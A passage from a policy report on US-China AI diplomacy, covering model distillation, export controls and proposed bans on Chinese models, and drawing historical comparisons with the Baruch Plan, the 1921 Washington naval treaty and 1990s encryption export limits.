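While the two governments prepared their dialogue, the US government was also trying to stop Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each would cost $500,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. The developer still needs a base model and chips to train it, but can avoid much of the research and trial and error that produced the original.

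The White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memo. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies repeated the charge and named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory is a warning and carries no penalty. Distillation is common in the industry and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

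Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that at talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls alone can't preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers can train their own models on the outputs of each new American one.

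The US may also restrict the use of Chinese models at home. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, proposed a similar ban for federal agencies.

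Such bans would apply to American buyers but target Chinese developers, so they count as restraint on rivals. They would take away customers without limiting what the developers can build. They resemble Beijing's order that state-funded data centres use Chinese chips. In both cases, a government worried about depending on a rival's technology uses public money to favour domestic suppliers.

### Whether pressure helps or prevents agreement

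McGuire argues that China won't accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. He wants any dialogue to deal only with safety and exclude export controls. In the meantime, he wants Washington to close the loopholes in those controls and widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks that if China felt far behind and threatened by American AI, it would want an agreement, even one that put only modest limits on the United States. He also expects that China would comply, for fear that superior American models would be used to detect cheating.

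McGuire draws a comparison with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. China has had no similar scare, and he would rather change its calculations through pressure than wait for a disaster to change them.

McGuire's plan needs the United States to use a bigger lead to negotiate limits on both countries, but Trump said in September that leading was a reason not to cooperate. A future president might think differently, but if the lead grew to two years, companies and officials who oppose limits would have an even stronger argument that America didn't need limits. The plan also depends on the controls working well. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a competitor that has fallen behind but still has a chance of winning may cut corners on safety.

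Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, agree with McGuire that export controls should stay out of the safety talks, but disagree about the purpose of the talks. They want regular exchanges rather than a negotiation. Specialists from each government would compare how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Each side would then act for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to restrict its open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold it back.

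That approach can start without trust or inspections. It works well for precautions that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as better protection against terrorists. It works less well for precautions that slow developers down, because a country that fears falling behind may adopt those only if its rival does too. Some kind of bargain is then hard to avoid.

Several Chinese scholars also favour starting with narrow topics. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their views, which are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to add other nuclear powers to the 2024 statement and develop more detailed rules. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear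 command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University disagrees more directly with McGuire. She argues that each side becomes less secure as the other seeks safety through technological advantage. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States had written alone. The Fudan researchers go further and call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This is hard to reconcile with keeping export controls out of the talks, as both McGuire and the Brookings authors propose. It also serves China's interests, since treating relief from controls as proof of good faith gives China, which is behind in AI, another way to ask for that relief.

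Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, thinks both governments have overused pressure. In his contribution to DigiChina, he calls escalating to de-escalate a "dead end", because each control invites retaliation that hurts companies and allies. The rare-earth dispute partly supports his view. Pressure produced an agreement in Busan, but the agreement mostly suspended the measures that each side had just used against the other.

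The 2026 talks also offer some support for McGuire. According to Lee, Beijing at first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos as American hype, then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools that China lacked. That gave it a stronger reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. But this pressure came from an American advance in AI rather than from tighter chip controls, and prominent Chinese figures had been calling for talks before Anthropic announced the model in April.

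Tighter controls did not stop the talks. BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on safety. Beijing's willingness to talk under pressure is encouraging, but talking requires it to give up little. A proposal that required China to delay a model or admit inspectors would test McGuire's theory much better, and Washington has not publicly made such a proposal.

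## Earlier US leads: nuclear weapons, battleships and encryption

The United States led in other powerful technologies before AI, and it used those leads in different ways. It had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it offered to give them up, but only after other countries had accepted controls. In 1921 it had the strongest warship-building programme, and it opened a conference by offering to scrap more warships than it asked any other country to scrap. In the 1990s it had most of the leading software companies, and it restricted exports of strong encryption while letting Americans use any encryption they liked. The encryption policy is the closest of the three to its AI policy.

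### The atomic monopoly

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* while American diplomats were proposing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The Act barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data intending to harm the United States could be executed. The Act still allowed for an international deal, because a later treaty would override it.

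The ban applied to Britain, which had merged its own bomb project into the American one in 1943. According to a UK Government factsheet, Britain restarted its own programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress allowed a little sharing in 1951, but the two countries did not resume a broad exchange of defence information until an agreement in July 1958, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, so the United States had less left to withhold. The ban probably delayed Britain by some years, but it did not stop an ally that already knew much of the science.

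The Act was just as strict at home. The government owned all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies needed a licence to use atomic energy, and nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons. This gave the government far more control over the entire industry than it has sought over AI developers. That control was also much easier to impose, because the technology came from a secret government project and no established companies had products to defend. The Act did not limit how many bombs the government itself could build.

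### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could legally run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once that it was a violation.

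Countries would settle the exact stages in a charter, but the order was roughly this:

1. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
2. It takes over the plants that produce dangerous amounts of bomb material.
3. Once the controls are working and punishments are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

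The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where the Soviet mines were. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much.

Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators. Most UN members at the time were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there. An earlier American report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

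Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), his draft treaty required members to promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy their stocks within three months. Measures to check compliance would come later. Only the United States had any stocks (about nine bombs), so it alone would have given up weapons at the start. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue, which was inspection.

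The Soviet position shifted a little in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables in which he and his foreign minister worked this out. Ten countries voted for Baruch's proposals in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

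A more generous American offer probably would not have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, concluded from a private talk with a Soviet diplomat that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection. But Washington never tried such a halt. Its officials feared the Soviet troops in Europe and saw the bomb as a substitute for the American forces that were going home.

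The plan also looks less generous because some officials expected the monopoly to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, predicted that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. Their prediction was close, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If Baruch's superiors believed them, they were offering to trade a short-lived advantage for permanent controls on everyone. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was among those who expected a longer lead, and thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years.

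### The treaties of 1963 and 1968

The United States accepted its first binding limits on nuclear weapons much later, when its lead was smaller. The table uses US government figures for US warheads and outside estimates for Soviet ones.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Agreement | What it limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | About 9 | 0 | Baruch Plan (failed) | Would have ended national bomb programmes |
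| 1963 | About 28,000 | About 4,200 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Where countries could test |
| 1968 | About 29,500 | About 9,400 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Which countries could have nuclear weapons |
| 1972 | About 26,500 | About 14,500 | SALT I | Numbers of missile launchers and missile defences |

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had informally paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. They left underground tests out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Countries can detect an atmospheric test without inspections by collecting its radioactive debris outside the tester's borders.

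The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, but the later ones were all underground. The treaty therefore did more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race, although it did make it harder for countries without a bomb to develop one.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member agreed not to acquire any and accepted inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. In return, these countries were promised help with peaceful nuclear energy and a commitment from all members, in Article VI, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or limit on warheads and gives nobody the power to inspect American weapons plants. The American stockpile fell by nearly 90% from its peak in 1967, but this owed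 more to later agreements with Moscow and the end of the Cold War than to Article VI.

The most demanding limits came last, in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers. The Soviet Union already had more land-based launchers. This fits the prediction that a leader accepts limits as its lead narrows, but four dates are weak evidence, and there may have been other reasons for the limits. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. The boldest American offer also doesn't fit the prediction, because it came in 1946, when the American lead was greatest.

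### Why Washington offered to scrap its own battleships

The 1921 naval conference is the best evidence that a country with a strong lead can accept real limits. Britain still had the largest fleet, but the United States was richer and building faster. On 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates in Washington with a detailed plan to stop building capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years and scrap many existing ones.

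The first three columns of figures come from the plan in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The last column gives the limits in the final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Country | Ships to give up | Their tonnage | Ships left | Final limit in tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
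| United States | 30 | 846,000 | 18 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 23, including four not yet begun | 583,000 | 22 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 17, including two not yet begun | 449,000 | 10 | 315,000 |

The American share was about 45% of the total tonnage. Hughes made the offer conditional on the other powers accepting the plan, saying that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone. The United States proposed this mutual restraint even though it could best afford to continue the naval arms race.

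The sacrifice was also smaller than it looked. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the 15 unfinished ships on Hughes's list, but finishing and running them would have cost a good deal more. Congress might well have refused to pay for them anyway, since the country was in a recession and Congress had voted overwhelmingly for Senator William Borah's resolution calling for a naval conference.

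President Warren Harding had wanted a big navy. John Maurer of the Naval War College describes Harding's calculations in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the American offer, but thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding told a journalist that if the others refused and "it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". After a refusal, he could have made a much better case to Congress for naval funding.

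Britain and Japan accepted largely because they feared losing that race. Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy, and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, worried about competing with "the greatest resources in the world". This supports McGuire's view that a rival may accept limits if it expects to fall far behind. But in 1921 the leading country was also willing to stop, and all three governments were under pressure at home to cut spending.

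Battleships were also easy to count. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but a country could hardly build a battleship without other governments noticing. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Navies had six months to disarm the ships on the first scrapping list and eighteen months to finish sinking them, breaking them up or turning them into targets. All the navies followed the same timetable, so none had to disarm first and hope that the others would do the same, as the Soviet Union would have had to do under the Baruch Plan.

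Hughes did not try to limit naval aircraft. He explained in his proposal that a limit was impractical because navies could easily adapt commercial aircraft. The treaty did limit aircraft carriers, since those are ships.

The ratio of American, British and Japanese tonnage was 5:5:3. It gave the United States equality with Britain, which no rival had enjoyed for generations, and held Japan to 60% of the American total, though Japanese admirals wanted 70%. American codebreakers had learned from Tokyo's cables what it would take to get a deal, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties. Japan accepted the lower figure in exchange for a ban on new fortifications on most Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Hughes doubted that Congress would ever pay to fortify them, so once again he was giving up something he did not expect to have. The ban still mattered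 to Japan because an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker when it reached the western Pacific.

The treaty worked well for about a decade. Spending fell and navies scrapped ships on schedule. But they competed in cruisers instead, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927 and another succeeded in 1930. Hardliners then gained control of the Japanese navy and demanded equality. On 15 January 1936 Japan walked out of the talks, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

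In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the historian Ernest May recalls that sceptics in the debate over the Baruch Plan cited the naval treaties as evidence that arms control needed strict enforcement. During the Cold War, the political scientist Hedley Bull pointed out that the treaties' limits on big guns had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and warned that limiting only one kind of nuclear weapon could similarly encourage work on other kinds.

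### Encryption: weak abroad, strong at home

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days. The same computer would need about 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key.

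American law had long treated encryption as a munition. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Americans could use keys of any length. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore published a 128-bit version for the United States and a 40-bit version for most of the world.

The export limits on encryption were meant to let the NSA keep reading foreign messages, as a 1996 compromise with the software company Lotus showed. Lotus could export a 64-bit version of its Notes program if the software gave the NSA 24 bits of each key. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

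Washington also tried to limit encryption at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held a spare set of keys, but the chip was voluntary and hardly anyone bought it. In 1997 the FBI director asked Congress to require that police be able to access encrypted messages inside the United States, but Congress did not pass such a law. Only the limits on foreigners remained, much as with AI, although the domestic limits on encryption were meant to help the police rather than make the technology safer.

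The export limit soon became hard to defend. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the encryption on a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, mostly with idle computers at his workplace and nearby universities. Software companies complained that foreign customers would not buy products that a student could break. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, many of them as strong as the American ones. More than half the members of the House sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

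Keeping the technology in the country was also nearly impossible. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published its source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and anyone abroad could scan the pages. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for source code violated the right to free speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

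The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in steps. In 1998 it raised the general limit to 56 bits. Late that year it also persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. In January 2000 the Commerce Department bureau now called BIS allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. No foreign government made a concession in return. Industry pressure explains the relaxation better than a change of party, since the same president had defended the controls for most of the decade.

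The weak encryption outlasted the rule. Websites and browsers everywhere had to support the export versions so that they could talk to each other, and many programmers never removed that support. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, called FREAK and Logjam, that made use of it. FREAK worked like this:

1. An attacker on the same network intercepts a browser's first message to a website and changes it to a request for export-grade encryption.
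2. The website still supports the old standard, so it replies with a weak 512-bit key. (This kind of key works differently from the 40-bit kind and has to be much longer.)
3. The browser hasn't asked for a weak key, but because of a programming error it accepts one.
4. The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing and can then read or change what the user sends.

The flaw affected browsers from Apple and Google, and the researchers demonstrated it on the NSA's own website. Fifteen years after the controls ended, Americans were less safe because of them, even though the controls had never applied to Americans. Chip controls don't carry this particular risk, because the chips American companies buy are not weakened. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is a closer comparison, because a rule about foreigners also took a product away from Americans.

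### What made the difference

How much the United States stood to lose from a limit seems to have mattered more than the size of its lead. In 1921 taxpayers paid for battleships, so a limit saved the government money and pleased Congress. In 1946 officials thought that giving up the bomb early would leave Europe exposed. American companies lost sales because of limits on encryption, and those companies had supporters in Congress. AI is closer to encryption, because private companies pay for most of its development and expect to profit from it. A government that limited AI development would give up tax revenue and growth, rather than save money as it did by limiting battleships.

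It also mattered how easily other countries could get the technology without American help. Anyone could copy an encryption program for free, and dozens of countries could write their own. Uranium plants took years to build, but the Soviet Union and Britain both built them. Advanced AI chips are more like uranium than software because very few factories can make them, so export controls on chips should last longer than the 40-bit limit did. A model's trained weights are more like encryption software, because a thief or a developer can copy them in minutes.

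AI would be harder to limit by treaty than battleships were. Governments can count chips and find most large data centres, but the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or recommend videos. The naval negotiators faced this difficulty with aircraft and did not limit them. Computing power is also a worse measure of an AI system than tonnage was of a battleship, which is why the 10^26 threshold went out of date so quickly.

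Three chosen cases can't establish a rule about leading states, and other cases would suggest different conclusions. In 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, although his scientific advisers had recommended against a crash programme and some of them wanted to seek an agreement with Moscow first. That looks like a leading state refusing to limit itself. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Nixon could act alone because the United States already had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. Few people in Washington would say that AI has little military use.
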